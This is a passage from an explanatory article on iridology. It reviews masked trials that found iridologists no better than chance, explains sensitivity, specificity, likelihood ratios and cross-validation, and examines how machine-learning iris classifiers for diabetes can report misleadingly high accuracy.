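# How Machine Learning Can Make an Invalid Diagnostic Method Look Accurate

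## What iridology claims and how a diagnostic test is judged

Iridology is an alternative medicine practice whose followers claim to detect disease anywhere in the body from the appearance of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. In most controlled trials where iridologists read irises without knowing the patients' diagnoses, they did no better than guessing. Yet *Iridology* (Iuliano, Veritti and Lanzetta, 2026), a review for eye doctors, lists three studies in which computer programs, guided by an iridology chart, used iris photographs to classify people as diabetic or healthy, with reported accuracies between 87% and 90%.

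### The charts and where they came from

An iridologist looks at the iris directly or in a photograph, notes its colours, spots and fibres, and compares them with a chart. *Evidence evaluation for the diagnostic accuracy of iridology* (Maujean, McFadden and Downes, 2023), a review for the Australian government, describes charts with 80 to 90 areas, each representing an organ or part of the body. Iridologists locate these areas by clock position. The kidney area is beside 6 o'clock in both eyes, on the side nearer the nose. According to *Iridology* (Ernst, 2000), the heart area is between 2 and 3 o'clock in the left iris, because iridologists read each half of the body in the eye on the same side.

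*The evolution of healthcare through the eye* traces the idea behind iridology to a German physician, Philip Meyen von Coburg, in 1665. The modern version begins with Ignaz von Peczely, a nineteenth-century Hungarian physician. According to *Iridology* (Worrall, Cannon and colleagues, 2002), he accidentally broke the leg of an owl he had caught and saw a dark stripe in its iris at 6 o'clock, on the same side as the broken leg. He later drew charts from his own observations and published a book on iris diagnosis in 1880.

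Nils Liljequist, a Swedish homeopath, noticed that his own eyes changed colour after he took quinine and iodine for malaria, and in 1893 he published an atlas of iris drawings. Iuliano and colleagues find this the most interesting of the founding stories because both drugs can alter the pigment cells of the iris. Liljequist had seen a side effect of the two medicines, but he took it as evidence that the iris reflects the state of every organ. In the 1950s Bernard Jensen, an American chiropractor, expanded the European charts into a map of 90 zones, which iridologists in North America still use widely.

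Practitioners made these charts without anatomical research. They looked at patients whose illnesses they already knew, picked out marks in the iris that seemed relevant, and assigned those marks to the sick organ. Irises are full of marks, so a practitioner who knows that a patient has a bad liver will always find a mark to assign to the liver. To test that label, someone would have to count how many people with healthy livers have the same mark. According to Iuliano and colleagues, the makers of the charts used no control group, masking or statistics at any stage.

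As expected, charts made this way disagree. Worrall (1983), in *Iridology*, an article in the magazine *The Skeptical Inquirer*, cites a count of more than 19 charts. Most put the leg at 6 o'clock, but they differ in where they place other parts of the body and in how they interpret the marks. Iuliano and colleagues call the main charts incompatible, with different organs in the same zones. Maujean and colleagues consider the variations minor and describe most charts as modifications of Jensen's. Even minor variations matter when someone crops one zone from a photograph for a computer to analyze, because a small shift around the clock face selects different tissue. Some charts have other purposes, such as the Rayid chart, which links the iris to personality and relationships.

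### No route from organ to iris

Jensen's explanation was that nerve fibres in the iris respond by reflex to changes in distant tissues. Anatomists know which nerves reach the iris, and *Ocular Autonomic Nervous System* (Wu, Zhao and Zhang, 2022) reviews what they do. Parasympathetic fibres from a cluster of nerve cells behind the eye narrow the pupil, and sympathetic fibres from the neck widen it. A branch of the trigeminal nerve, the main sensory nerve of the face, carries touch, pain and temperature signals from the eye and releases substances that act on nearby muscle and blood vessels. No known pathway among these could make a disease of the pancreas produce a mark at a particular place in the iris. Disorders of the autonomic nerves can affect the pupil, as Wu and colleagues note, but doctors detect them from how the pupil reacts.

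Iridologists reply that the autonomic nervous system connects the eye to nearly every part of the body, which is true in a loose sense. But Worrall points out that this connection doesn't mean the iris receives information about every organ, just as owning a telephone doesn't mean you receive the president's calls.

The charts also match each eye to its own side of the body, so iridologists read the right kidney in the right eye, but the brain mostly controls and monitors the opposite side. Jensen proposed that the signal passes through the optic nerve, where it crosses a second time and ends up on the correct side. Worrall objects that the optic nerve carries signals mainly from the eye to the brain, that no evidence connects its fibres to the iris, and that only half of them cross. Some proponents argue instead that the iris and the nervous system partly share an embryonic origin. Iuliano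 and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, any two structures with that origin would have to display each other's diseases.

The reliability of iris recognition is weaker evidence against iridology than it looks. Security systems can identify people by their irises, which suggests that the iris changes too little to record a lifetime of illness. *IREX VI*, a study by Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that aging has a very small effect on the accuracy of iris recognition. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* describes a dispute over the study's methods. More importantly, the study covered a healthy population and left out illness, so it cannot show whether illness marks the iris. Some changes in the iris do have a scientific basis. The University of Cambridge's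 *Iridology*, a page on iris recognition, mentions the pigment that develops in a baby's first months, the effect of some glaucoma drops, and freckles.

The lack of a mechanism makes iridology unlikely to work but does not rule it out. As Worrall grants, doctors have long relied on observations that they could not yet explain. A test that reliably separated the sick from the healthy would be useful even if no one knew why it worked. Researchers can check whether iridology does this by counting how often its diagnoses are right and wrong.

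### Judging a diagnostic test

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports on diagnostic tests, defines the standard terms. The index test is the test being evaluated, which here is a reading of the iris by a person or a program. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing who has the disease, such as a blood glucose test for diabetes. Researchers apply both to the same people and compare the results. *STARD 2015* reserves the older term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors.

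Iridology makes it hard to agree on a reference standard. Jensen held that conditions visible in the iris today may not appear in the body for years, and Worrall noted that this lets an iridologist explain every false alarm as a disease still to come. Iridologists also diagnose conditions that medicine does not recognise, such as a "toxic bowel settlement", and no accepted test can confirm or rule those out. A fair trial therefore needs a condition that is present now and beyond dispute. Worrall and colleagues chose broken arms and legs, which an X-ray can confirm and which resemble the injury to von Peczely's owl.

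The reader of the index test should also be masked, meaning that they do not know the patient's diagnosis or history. Someone who meets the patient can notice age, weight or shortness of breath and pick up hints in conversation, so the verdict no longer depends on the iris alone. Photographs remove most of these clues, and Jensen himself wrote that a perfect colour photograph was enough, without the patient present. The doctor interpreting the reference test should likewise not know the iris reading, because they may lean towards it when the reference result is doubtful. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report both kinds of masking. In the literature that Ernst collected, every evaluation without a control group favoured iridology.

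Suppose now that a clinic gives a new test to 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease according to the reference standard. These numbers are invented:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Test negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here (80 + 720) / 1,000, again 80%.

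Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a diagnostic test. If 100 of 1,000 people are sick, a program that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate but finds none of the sick people.

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it matters most to a patient who has just tested positive. Here it is 80 of 260, or about 31%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. If researchers gave the same test to 100 patients and 100 healthy people, they would get 80 correct positives and 20 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 80%. Studies of iris classifiers usually recruit patients and healthy people in roughly equal numbers.

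Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common the disease is in this direct way, but they can change with the setting, how patients come to be tested, and which tests they have already had. Bossuyt and colleagues reject the common textbook view that these measures are fixed properties of a test. A study that uses only healthy people as controls may give figures that do not hold in a clinic.

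The likelihood ratio measures how much a result changes the odds of disease. For a positive result, it is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do, which here is 80% / 20% = 4. Before the test, the odds of disease in the clinic were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by 4, giving odds of 4 to 9, which is the same 31% chance as before. For a negative result, the ratio is 20% / 80% = 0.25, and the chance of disease falls from 10% to just under 3%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A coin toss comes up heads for half of the sick and half of the healthy, so a person who gets heads still has a 10% chance of disease.

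Many tests and most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more sick people but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the chance that the test scores a random patient above a random healthy person. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in three of the four possible patient-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

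### How a classifier is trained and tested

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes, so nobody has to write a rule such as "a dark spot here means diabetes". Researchers supply photographs, or measurements from them, each with a label such as "diabetic" or "healthy". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Any difference between the two groups of pictures can improve the match, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

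A program can match its training examples very well and still be useless. With few examples and many adjustable numbers, training can fit chance details of the particular pictures, such as one patient's eyelashes or the reflection of a flash in another's eye. Because of this problem, called overfitting, researchers need a test set of people who played no part in training. They compare the program's results for those people with the reference standard, fill in a table like the one above and calculate the same measures.

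Medical researchers seldom have enough patients for large, separate training and test sets, and *Artificial Intelligence in Thyroid Field* gives this as the usual reason for cross-validation. With 200 people, for example, researchers can form ten groups of 20, called folds, then train a classifier on nine folds and test it on the tenth. They then train a new classifier from scratch with a different fold held back, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once. The reported performance is the average over the ten rounds. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, call the method a popular way to develop and validate artificial intelligence for health care.

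Cross-validation detects ordinary overfitting if the researchers keep each held-back group out of every step of training, but it cannot detect a flaw that affects the data from all 200 people. If the researchers photographed the patients in one room and the healthy volunteers in another, the difference in lighting appears in the training and test data in all ten rounds, and that alone can make the average high. To catch such a flaw, researchers need external validation, which means testing the finished classifier on people from another place or time.

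Someone who has to judge a report of 90% accuracy for a diagnostic method can work through these questions in order:

1. What have masked trials of the method already found?
2. What does the classifier predict, from which part of the picture, and who decided the correct answers?
3. Did any information about the test cases reach the classifier during training?
4. Do the patients and the healthy people differ in something besides the disease, such as age or the camera?
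5. Do the published numbers agree with one another, and what would they mean at the disease's real frequency?
6. Could the picture contain a genuine sign of the disease?
7. Which of these faults can reporting standards and appraisal tools detect?
8. What lends the claim authority, apart from its evidence?
9. Who checks the software before it reaches patients?
10. What evidence should a regulator, a hospital or a buyer demand first?

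## What masked trials of iridologists found

Ernst, of the University of Exeter's department of complementary medicine, searched for every test of iridology published up to the end of 1998 and collected 77 publications. Most were reviews, comments or descriptions of the technique. Seventeen tried to measure its accuracy, and only four of those had both a control group and a masked reader. None of the four found any benefit. Iuliano and colleagues describe an earlier systematic review by Ernst, from 1999, that also counted four masked studies. It included a small study of heart disease that favoured iridology, which his later article leaves out, listing a trial of three people instead.

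Researchers have since run trials on cancer, fractures and appendicitis. Maujean and colleagues reviewed the field for Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). The original articles often left out key figures, so the reviewers calculated sensitivity, specificity and accuracy from the published counts. Most of the percentages below come from their tables.

### Kidney disease

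Simon, Worthen and Mitas (1979), in *An Evaluation of Iridology*, photographed both eyes of 143 people, 48 with kidney disease and 95 without. Their reference standard was a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The average level was 6.5 mg/dL in the patients and 0.8 in the controls, and some patients needed dialysis. Three iridologists and three ophthalmologists viewed the slides in random order, without knowing anyone's history or how many people were ill. The ophthalmologists had no experience of iridology and could judge the photographs however they liked.

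| Reader | Patients called ill (of 48) | Healthy people called ill (of 95) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridologist 1 | 27 | 41 | 56.3% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Iridologist 2 | 18 | 53 | 37.5% | 44.2% | 42.0% |
| Iridologist 3 | 42 | 84 | 87.5% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| Ophthalmologist 1 | 26 | 36 | 54.2% | 62.1% | 59.4% |
| Ophthalmologist 2 | 25 | 49 | 52.1% | 48.4% | 49.7% |
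| Ophthalmologist 3 | 11 | 23 | 22.9% | 75.8% | 58.0% |

The third iridologist called 42 of the 48 patients ill, a sensitivity of 87.5%, but also called 84 of the 95 healthy people ill, a specificity of only 11.6%. The sensitivity is misleading on its own because this iridologist called 126 of the 143 people (88%) ill. Someone who called 88% of people ill at random would, on average, catch 88% of the patients and wrongly label 88% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 87.5% / 88.4% = 0.99, so a positive verdict from this iridologist barely changes the probability that the person is ill. Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 100% for anyone who guesses, however often they say "ill", and the third iridologist's add up to 99.1%.

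Calling all 143 people healthy would have given an accuracy of 66%, which beats all six readers.

Relias Media's *Iridology as a Diagnostic Tool* mentions that one ophthalmologist reached statistical significance, with a P value of 0.035. Someone guessing would do at least that well only 3.5% of the time. But if all six readers were guessing, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. It would also be odd for iridology to work if the only reader who succeeded was an eye doctor who did not practise it.

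### Gallbladder disease

In the next trial, in the Netherlands in 1988, Knipschild tested five leading iridologists on inflamed gallbladders with stones, which, according to Ernst, the iridologists had said were impossible to overlook. The 39 patients were due to have their gallbladders removed the next day, when surgeons confirmed the disease. The 39 controls matched them in age and sex, and ultrasound had shown no gallstones. The iridologists received colour slides of the right iris, where the charts put the gallbladder, and graded each one from "definite" to "definitely not", with "do not know" as an option.

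The first iridologist judged 19 of the 39 patients and 18 of the 39 controls to be ill. The likelihood ratio of a positive verdict is (19/39) / (18/39), or about 1.06. For someone with a 10% chance of gallbladder disease, a positive verdict raises that chance to 10.5% and a negative one lowers it to 9.6%, changes too small to affect a doctor's decision.

The third iridologist did best, with 60% correct, but answered "do not know" for 15 people. Among the rest, the iridologist identified 21 of 30 patients, a sensitivity of 70%. Nine of the 15 were also patients, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to 21 of 39, or 54%. Even without that correction, chance could easily produce one result this good among five iridologists.

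### Cancer

Herber and colleagues published a similar trial from Cologne in 2008. They photographed the irises of 29 patients about to have surgery for colorectal cancer and of 29 people whose colonoscopy had found no tumour. The groups matched in age, sex and previous illness. Most of the cancers were advanced. Maujean and colleagues list 24 of the 29 in the two highest categories of tumour growth. One iridologist identified 17 of the patients but called 16 of the healthy people ill. The other identified 16 patients and called 14 healthy people ill. Their accuracy was 52% and 53%.

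In 2005, Münstedt and colleagues set a harder test, closer to an ordinary consultation. An experienced iridologist examined 110 people in person with an iris microscope. Covers hid everything but their eyes, and the iridologist could not talk to them. Sixty-eight had cancer of the breast, ovary, uterus, prostate or colorectum, and 42 did not. The iridologist did not know that the trial was about cancer and, as Ernst notes, could suggest up to five diagnoses for each person. The iridologist found the cancer in 3 of the 68 patients, a sensitivity of 4%.

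The recalculated table also shows perfect specificity, with no false alarms among its 41 controls, but this means very little because there were only three positive verdicts. Three names drawn at random from the 109 people in the table would all be cancer patients about one time in four. The trial's one real weakness is that the patients had been diagnosed between three months and five years earlier, so surgeons may already have removed some of the tumours.

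### Fractures and appendicitis

Worrall and colleagues tested whether iridologists could detect broken limbs, an injury they chose because of von Peczely's owl. They first planned to photograph athletes before and after an injury, but of the 358 people they photographed, only one had a serious enough injury during the school year. They then recruited 30 patients with broken arms or legs from two hospitals, photographed them between the 3rd and 14th day after the fracture, and compared them with 30 controls. Three practising iridologists were right about 43%, 55% and 47% of the people they judged. Ten optometry students, given an iris chart and a brief introduction, were right 53% of the time.

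The article reports 729 verdicts from the students, although ten people judging 60 cases could give at most 600, and it does not explain the difference. The verdicts are still split almost evenly between right and wrong, so a different count would be unlikely to change the result in the iridologists' favor.

Some iridologists believe that anaesthesia blocks nerve signals to the iris, so that after an organ is removed, the iris keeps showing the organ's condition before surgery. If so, people who lost their appendix to appendicitis should carry a permanent mark. Frank, Ferreira and Pellow (2013) tested this in *The validity and reliability of iridology*. Three readers looked at photographs of 30 such people and 30 others. Two iridologists with 9 and 11 years of practice scored 53% and 42%. Frank, who had taken a week-long course, scored 40%, even though she had recruited the participants and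 taken the photographs, which could have helped her recognise some of them. The three readers' verdicts showed no significant agreement, although two of the readers used the same software to lay Jensen's chart over the picture.

This table summarises the iridologists' results in the five trials that the Australian reviewers accepted:

| Trial | Condition | Patients and controls | Iridologists | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
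|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | Kidney disease | 48 and 95 | 3 | 38–88% | 12–57% | 37–57% |
| Knipschild | Gallbladder disease | 39 and 39 | 5 | 49–70% | 41–54% | 47–60% |
| Worrall and colleagues | Broken arm or leg | 30 and 30 | 3 | 40–62% | 33–50% | 43–55% |
| Münstedt and colleagues | Five cancers | 68 and 42 | 1 | 4% | 100% | 40% |
| Herber and colleagues | Colorectal cancer | 29 and 29 | 2 | 55–59% | 45–52% | 52–53% |

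### Studies that favoured iridology

Three studies reported positive results. In the first, published in 1986, Popescu and Waniek studied 23 people, some of whom had mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. They used an automatic device rather than an iridologist to measure how dark each photograph was, and found a significant difference between patients and controls. Iuliano and colleagues could not establish whether the researchers had masked the readings properly. A sample this small can also produce a difference by chance.

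The second is the best evidence that iridologists have. Stearn and Swanepoel (2007), in *Identifying Hearing Loss by Means of Iridology*, photographed the eyes of 50 South African teenagers with hearing loss and 50 with normal hearing. Without meeting them, an iridologist correctly identified 16 of 27 with hearing loss and 21 of 26 without, an accuracy of 70%. The likelihood ratio of a positive verdict is about 3, far better than in any of the trials above. Stearn and Swanepoel call this promising but admit that ordinary hearing tests do much better.

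The iridologist rejected 47 of the 100 photographs for poor quality, which left the groups of 27 and 26. She did not know who was deaf, so the rejections need not have biased the result. The groups' average ages were 16 and 17.5 years, and the researchers had not matched them for eye colour. Differences in age or eye colour could have given a masked reader a clue to who was deaf that was unrelated to the ear.

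The study also exists in two versions with different results. The abstract of *Identifying Hearing Loss by Means of Iridology* on the journal's website gives a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 34% and no significant relationship. Groups of 27 and 26 cannot produce those percentages, but 38 of 50 and 17 of 50 can, so the figures may come from an analysis of all 100 teenagers, before anyone discarded photographs. Neither version explains the difference, but if this guess is right, the favourable result appeared only after the exclusions.

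The third study, by Aishwarya and colleagues in 2025, tested iridology for abnormalities of the reproductive system in 100 women, with ultrasound as the reference standard. It reported a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 56%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. According to the abstract, which Ernst reproduces on his website, every woman had an iris examination, a clinical assessment and an ultrasound scan. The study was unmasked, and someone who knows a woman's symptoms can do better than chance without looking at her eyes.

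Unfavourable results also came from weak studies. In 1996, Buchanan and colleagues compared 30 patients with ulcerative colitis, 25 with coronary heart disease, 30 with asthma and 30 with psoriasis against matched controls, and found no difference beyond chance. The Australian reviewers excluded that study because of its high risk of bias. Cockburn's controlled trial of 1981 included only three people, whom he photographed when they were healthy and again when they were ill. He found no changes, but the sample was too small to show much.

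### The iridologists' objections

Some iridologists in the kidney trial objected that they were not used to working from photographs. The objection is fair for that trial but weaker for the others. Worrall and colleagues asked several iridologists, including Jensen, for advice on their design, and one supplied the camera. Their readers could also reject poor slides, and did slightly worse on the slides they preferred (47% correct) than on all the slides they accepted (48%). The iridologist in the Münstedt trial examined living eyes through a microscope and missed 65 of 68 cancers. The best result for iridology, in the hearing study, came from photographs.

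Another objection is that iridologists read the whole iris to assess the whole person, whereas most trials ask about one organ. Maujean and colleagues found no study that examined the whole iris for disease anywhere in the body, and they lowered their confidence in the evidence partly for this reason. Yet a question about one organ should be easier, because the iridologist knows which disease to look for and only has to answer yes or no. Münstedt and colleagues came closest to normal practice by asking an open question and allowing five guesses per person, and their iridologist found the fewest patients. That trial had only one iridologist, so it would be worth repeating with more.

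A poor choice of readers is unlikely to explain these results. Jensen, who had his own iridology chart, was one of the three iridologists in the kidney trial, according to McGill University's page on iridology, and Knipschild's readers were also leading practitioners. Experience gave little or no advantage in the trials that compared readers. The students in the fracture trial scored slightly above the iridologists, and the most experienced reader in the appendicitis trial did little better than the novice. A few gifted iridologists could still exist, but to show it, someone would have to pick out the best readers in one masked trial and see whether they stay ahead in a second.

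Iridologists can still explain a false alarm by saying that the disease will develop later. Some say instead that the client is only susceptible to it, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that assesses medical claims. Neither explanation accounts for missed cases. Of the 29 people who had cancer at the time, one of Herber's two iridologists missed 12 and the other missed 13.

### What "low certainty" means

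The Australian government removed health insurance rebates for iridology in 2019. To help it decide whether to restore them, Maujean and colleagues searched 13 databases up to May 2022. They excluded the machine-learning studies, which they did not consider representative of how iridologists work in Australia. From the five studies they included, they concluded "with low certainty" that iridology is not an effective diagnostic tool.

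The reviewers used GRADE, which rates how far a body of evidence can be trusted on four levels from high to very low. "Low" means that the true accuracy might be markedly different from the estimate. The estimate is still that iridologists do no better than guessing, so the rating doesn't imply that iridology might well work. The evidence for each condition started at "high" and lost one level because there was only one small study of it. For four of the five conditions, it lost another level because the studies covered only part of the iris. For cancer, it lost the second level because the results were imprecise.

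The reviewers report 1,197 participants, but the five studies enrolled only about 450 people. The larger number seems to count repeated readings of the same person as separate participants, since the fracture table lists 62 patients for a trial that had 30.

Missing studies are another reason for caution, though they could shift the results either way. The reviewers note that researchers often don't publish when they find no effect, so unpublished trials would probably make iridology look worse. But the reviewers also left 15 studies in other languages untranslated, and the five with abstracts were mostly favorable. One of these, by Zaikova and colleagues, examined 817 people and reported a mark in the correct zone for 80% of them. The abstract omits how often people with a healthy organ had a mark in the same zone, and without that figure the 80% is as uninformative as the third kidney reader's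 87.5%.

In a 2026 appraisal of nine studies, Iuliano and colleagues rated patient selection as a high risk of bias in the kidney disease and gallbladder disease trials and in both kinds of cancer trial, because the researchers had recruited sick and healthy people separately. The Australian reviewers rated patient selection in these trials as a low or unclear risk, and considered Knipschild's trial low risk overall. Separate recruitment usually makes a test look better than it is, so if Iuliano and colleagues are right, the iridologists failed even in trials whose design should have favored them.

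The two reviews also differ on which studies to count. Iuliano and colleagues include Buchanan's trial and the hearing study, which the Australian reviewers excluded for high risk of bias, and they omit the fracture trial. Neither lists the appendicitis trial. Maujean and colleagues answer "no" on their form to whether readers in the kidney trial worked without knowing the diagnoses, but according to the abstract by Simon and colleagues, the readers had no information about patient history. The form is probably mistaken. These disagreements affect how much to trust each study, but both reviews reach the same verdict on iridology.

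### What to expect from a classifier

The reviewers did not combine the trials because the diseases were too different. As a rough total, 13 iridologists gave 1,001 definite verdicts in the kidney, gallbladder, colorectal cancer and fracture trials. They called the person ill in 253 of 448 verdicts on sick people (56%) and 319 of 553 verdicts on healthy people (58%). Several iridologists judged the same people, so the verdicts are not all independent, but there is no sign that the iridologists could tell sick people's irises from healthy people's.

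These trials were too small to rule out a slight ability but large enough to rule out a strong one in the conditions they tested. Where the Australian reviewers calculated a 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracies that fit the data reasonably well), no iridologist's interval went above 67%. A program with a reported accuracy of 90% from a zone on the same charts would have to find something that Jensen and the other iridologists could not see.

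A program might succeed where human readers failed, since it can measure differences in brightness or texture that are too faint for a person to notice. Trials of human readers cannot rule this out. In 1996, however, Buchanan and colleagues tested a program that looked for the features iridologists describe, and it could not tell patients from controls either. If a program succeeded by using some other feature, that would be a discovery about the iris, but it would not show that the iridologists' charts were right.

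The biggest gap in the record is diabetes, the disease that iris classifiers most often target. Neither review includes a masked trial in which iridologists tried to detect it. The Australian reviewers found one study, with 42 participants, in which people examined iris images for signs of diabetes, but excluded it for high risk of bias. So no trial directly contradicts a claim of 90% accuracy for diabetes. But practitioners assigned the pancreas zone in the same way as the kidney and gallbladder zones, which failed when researchers tested them. Before seeing any data, a reader should expect the pancreas zone to do no better.

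## How iris classifiers are built and what they are trained to predict

Researchers who build iris classifiers for diabetes usually start from the pancreas zone of an iridology chart. Most report accuracies between 80% and 96%, far above those of iridologists in the masked trials. To judge these figures, a reader needs to know which part of the iris image the program received and who decided the correct answers.

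### From photograph to verdict

*Development of Diabetic and Related Disease Identification System Using IRIS* (Samant, 2020), a doctoral thesis from the Thapar Institute in India, describes the usual method in detail. Samant used an infrared iris scanner to photograph both eyes of 338 people, 180 with type 2 diabetes and 158 without. Samant chose infrared because soft and damaged tissues absorb and scatter it differently. But infrared pictures are grey, and colour is one of the main things an iridologist looks at, so even a successful program of this kind would use different evidence from an iridologist's.

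The program first finds the iris. It measures how sharply the brightness changes at each point, keeps the points with the sharpest changes, and looks for the two circles that pass through the most of them. One circle marks the edge of the pupil and the other marks the outer edge of the iris. Eyelids, lashes and reflections can cause errors at this step, and those errors affect every later step.

Next, the program unrolls the ring into a rectangle, a method that John Daugman devised for iris recognition. Each point in the iris gets an angle θ around the pupil and a distance r, which runs from 0 at the pupil to 1 at the outer edge. Its horizontal position in the original photograph is

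x(r, θ) = (1 − r) · x_pupil(θ) + r · x_outer(θ)

and the same formula gives the vertical position. A point with r = 0.5 is halfway across the ring whether the pupil is wide or narrow, so pictures of different eyes line up. Samant's rectangles measure 360 by 720 pixels. If the long side covers the full circle, each hour on the clock face is a strip 60 pixels wide.

The program then cuts out the region of interest, the only part of the picture that the classifier will receive. Samant used three pieces of the iris that iridology links to the pancreas: one for the head, between 7 and 8 o'clock in the right eye, and two for the body and tail, between 7 and 8 and between 4 and 5 o'clock in the left.

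In the older type of system, the classifier receives only numbers that describe the cropped picture. Some of these are simple, such as the average brightness. Others describe texture by comparing neighbouring pixels. Contrast, for example, is the average squared difference between neighbours. A row of pixels with grey levels 1, 1, 4, 4 has differences of 0, 3 and 0, which gives a contrast of 3. The row 1, 4, 1, 4 has the same average brightness, but every difference is 3, so its contrast is 9. Samant also used the wavelet transform to split each picture into a coarse version and several layers of fine detail, and measured each layer in the same way. This produced 180 numbers per person.

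Samant ranked the numbers by how well each one separated the two groups, kept between 10 and 50 of them, and gave these to six types of classifier. Three ranking methods and five list lengths brought the total to 90 combinations. Their accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation ranged from 51% to 90%, and a few scored below the 53% that calling everyone diabetic would have achieved. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its accuracy is probably somewhat overstated, because luck helps decide which of 90 results is highest.

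The simplest systems convert the zone to black and white, calculate the proportion of black pixels, and classify the organ as normal or abnormal by comparing that proportion with a cut-off. Newer systems use a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the cropped picture during training.

### What the studies report

Iuliano and colleagues tabulate the three best-known diabetes studies. Bansal, Agarwal and Sharma published the earliest in 2015, using only the left eye and four-fold cross-validation. Samant and Agarwal published the other two in 2018, and a later experiment from Samant's thesis in 2019. *Smartphone-Based Iris Imaging and Deep Learning for Non-Invasive Diabetes Screening*, a conference abstract from Chennai by Damodaran, Bharghavy and colleagues, is the newest of the larger studies. They photographed irises with a phone and a clip-on lens, and held out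 115 people as a test set.

| Study | People with and without diabetes | What the program received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, 2015 | 40 and 40 | Pancreas zone, left eye | 87.5% |
| Samant and Agarwal, 2018 | 100 and 100 | Pancreas zone | 89.6% |
| Samant and Agarwal, 2018 | 180 and 158 | Pancreas zone, both eyes | 89.6% |
| Samant and Agarwal, 2019 | 250 and 84 | Pancreas zone, both eyes, and 20 personal details | 95.8% |
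| Damodaran and colleagues | 264 and 131 | Pancreas zone, phone photographs | 93.9% |

The last figure is calculated from the published sensitivity of 93.5% and specificity of 95.5%. The specificity is based on only 22 healthy people in the test set, one of whom the program misclassified.

The 95.8% in the 2019 study comes from the iris combined with 20 personal details, including age, weight, blood pressure, family history of diabetes, and whether the person took medicine for any chronic disease. Body mass index, blood pressure, family history and age were among the 30 most useful items. Samant compares the result with other researchers' programs, which were tested on different people, so the comparison doesn't show how much the iris added. One of those programs reached 97.4% from health details without an iris picture, although over 90% of the people in its dataset belonged to one group.

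Other results are lower. A VGG-16 convolutional network working on the pancreas zone had an accuracy of 80%. It found every diabetic person but also called 40% of the healthy people diabetic. Its likelihood ratio for a positive result is 100% / 40% = 2.5, which would raise a 10% chance of diabetes to about 22%. *Neural network-based diagnosis of type 2 diabetes using an iridology approach* (Ahmed and Yaseen, 2026) used only the zone assigned to the head of the pancreas in the right iris. It tested five neural networks with 2 to 20 folds, and the best combination reached 83.2% accuracy.

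Some datasets are very small or lopsided. Ahuja's master's thesis, *An Improved Algorithm for the Detection of Diabetes using Iris Images* (2016), used 59 images supplied by Bansal, 47 from diabetic people and 12 from healthy ones. Ahuja reports an improvement of 5.72% over earlier methods. If the comparison is with Bansal's 87.5%, the new accuracy is 93.2%, or 55 of the 59 images. A classifier that labeled every image diabetic would have been right on 47 of them, or about 80%.

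Researchers have built similar programs for the kidney, heart, lung, liver and stomach. *Recent Advances in Iridology based Disease Detection* (Ahmed and Yaseen, 2025) reviews work from 2009 to 2024 and lists accuracies from 55% to 99.92%. The highest comes from a diabetes study of 230 people by Fernandez-Grandon and colleagues, who made altered copies of the photographs until they had 1,300 images. Unless the researchers kept all copies of each person's photographs in either the training set or the test set, the program may have been trained on near-duplicates of its test images.

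### Labels from medical tests

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so its accuracy can be no more meaningful than those labels. The best iris studies took their labels from a medical test, so high accuracy in them at least concerns the disease itself. Samant measured blood glucose after an overnight fast and again two hours after a meal. Of the four diabetes studies that Maujean and colleagues appraised in detail, three used a blood glucose test and one did not report its method.

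Even so, these programs learned to recognise people who already had a diagnosis, whereas a screening program would have to find people who do not yet know they are ill. Samant's diabetic group had had diabetes for 7 years on average and Bansal's for about 8, and Damodaran and colleagues included only people who had had it for more than a year.

Samant argues that the program also works early in the disease, because it was good at distinguishing healthy people from people who had had diabetes for less than two years. But those people had been diagnosed too, and Samant notes in the introduction that complications can begin 5 to 10 years before diagnosis. According to Iuliano and colleagues, Bansal's team found that its program misclassified some patients whose diabetes was well controlled. People with mild, undiagnosed diabetes might be just as hard to detect.

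Researchers can also choose the wrong medical test. In another experiment, Samant trained programs to detect diabetic kidney disease from the kidney zones and reported an accuracy of 94.5%. Of the 83 diabetic people, Samant counted 41 as having kidney disease because their filtration rate, which measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood, was below 90. But Samant explains that doctors diagnose this disease from albumin, a protein, in the urine. A filtration rate a little below 90 is common in older people with healthy kidneys, so some of the 41 may not have had kidney disease. The 94.5% measures how well the program predicted whether a person's filtration rate was below 90.

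### Labels from iridologists

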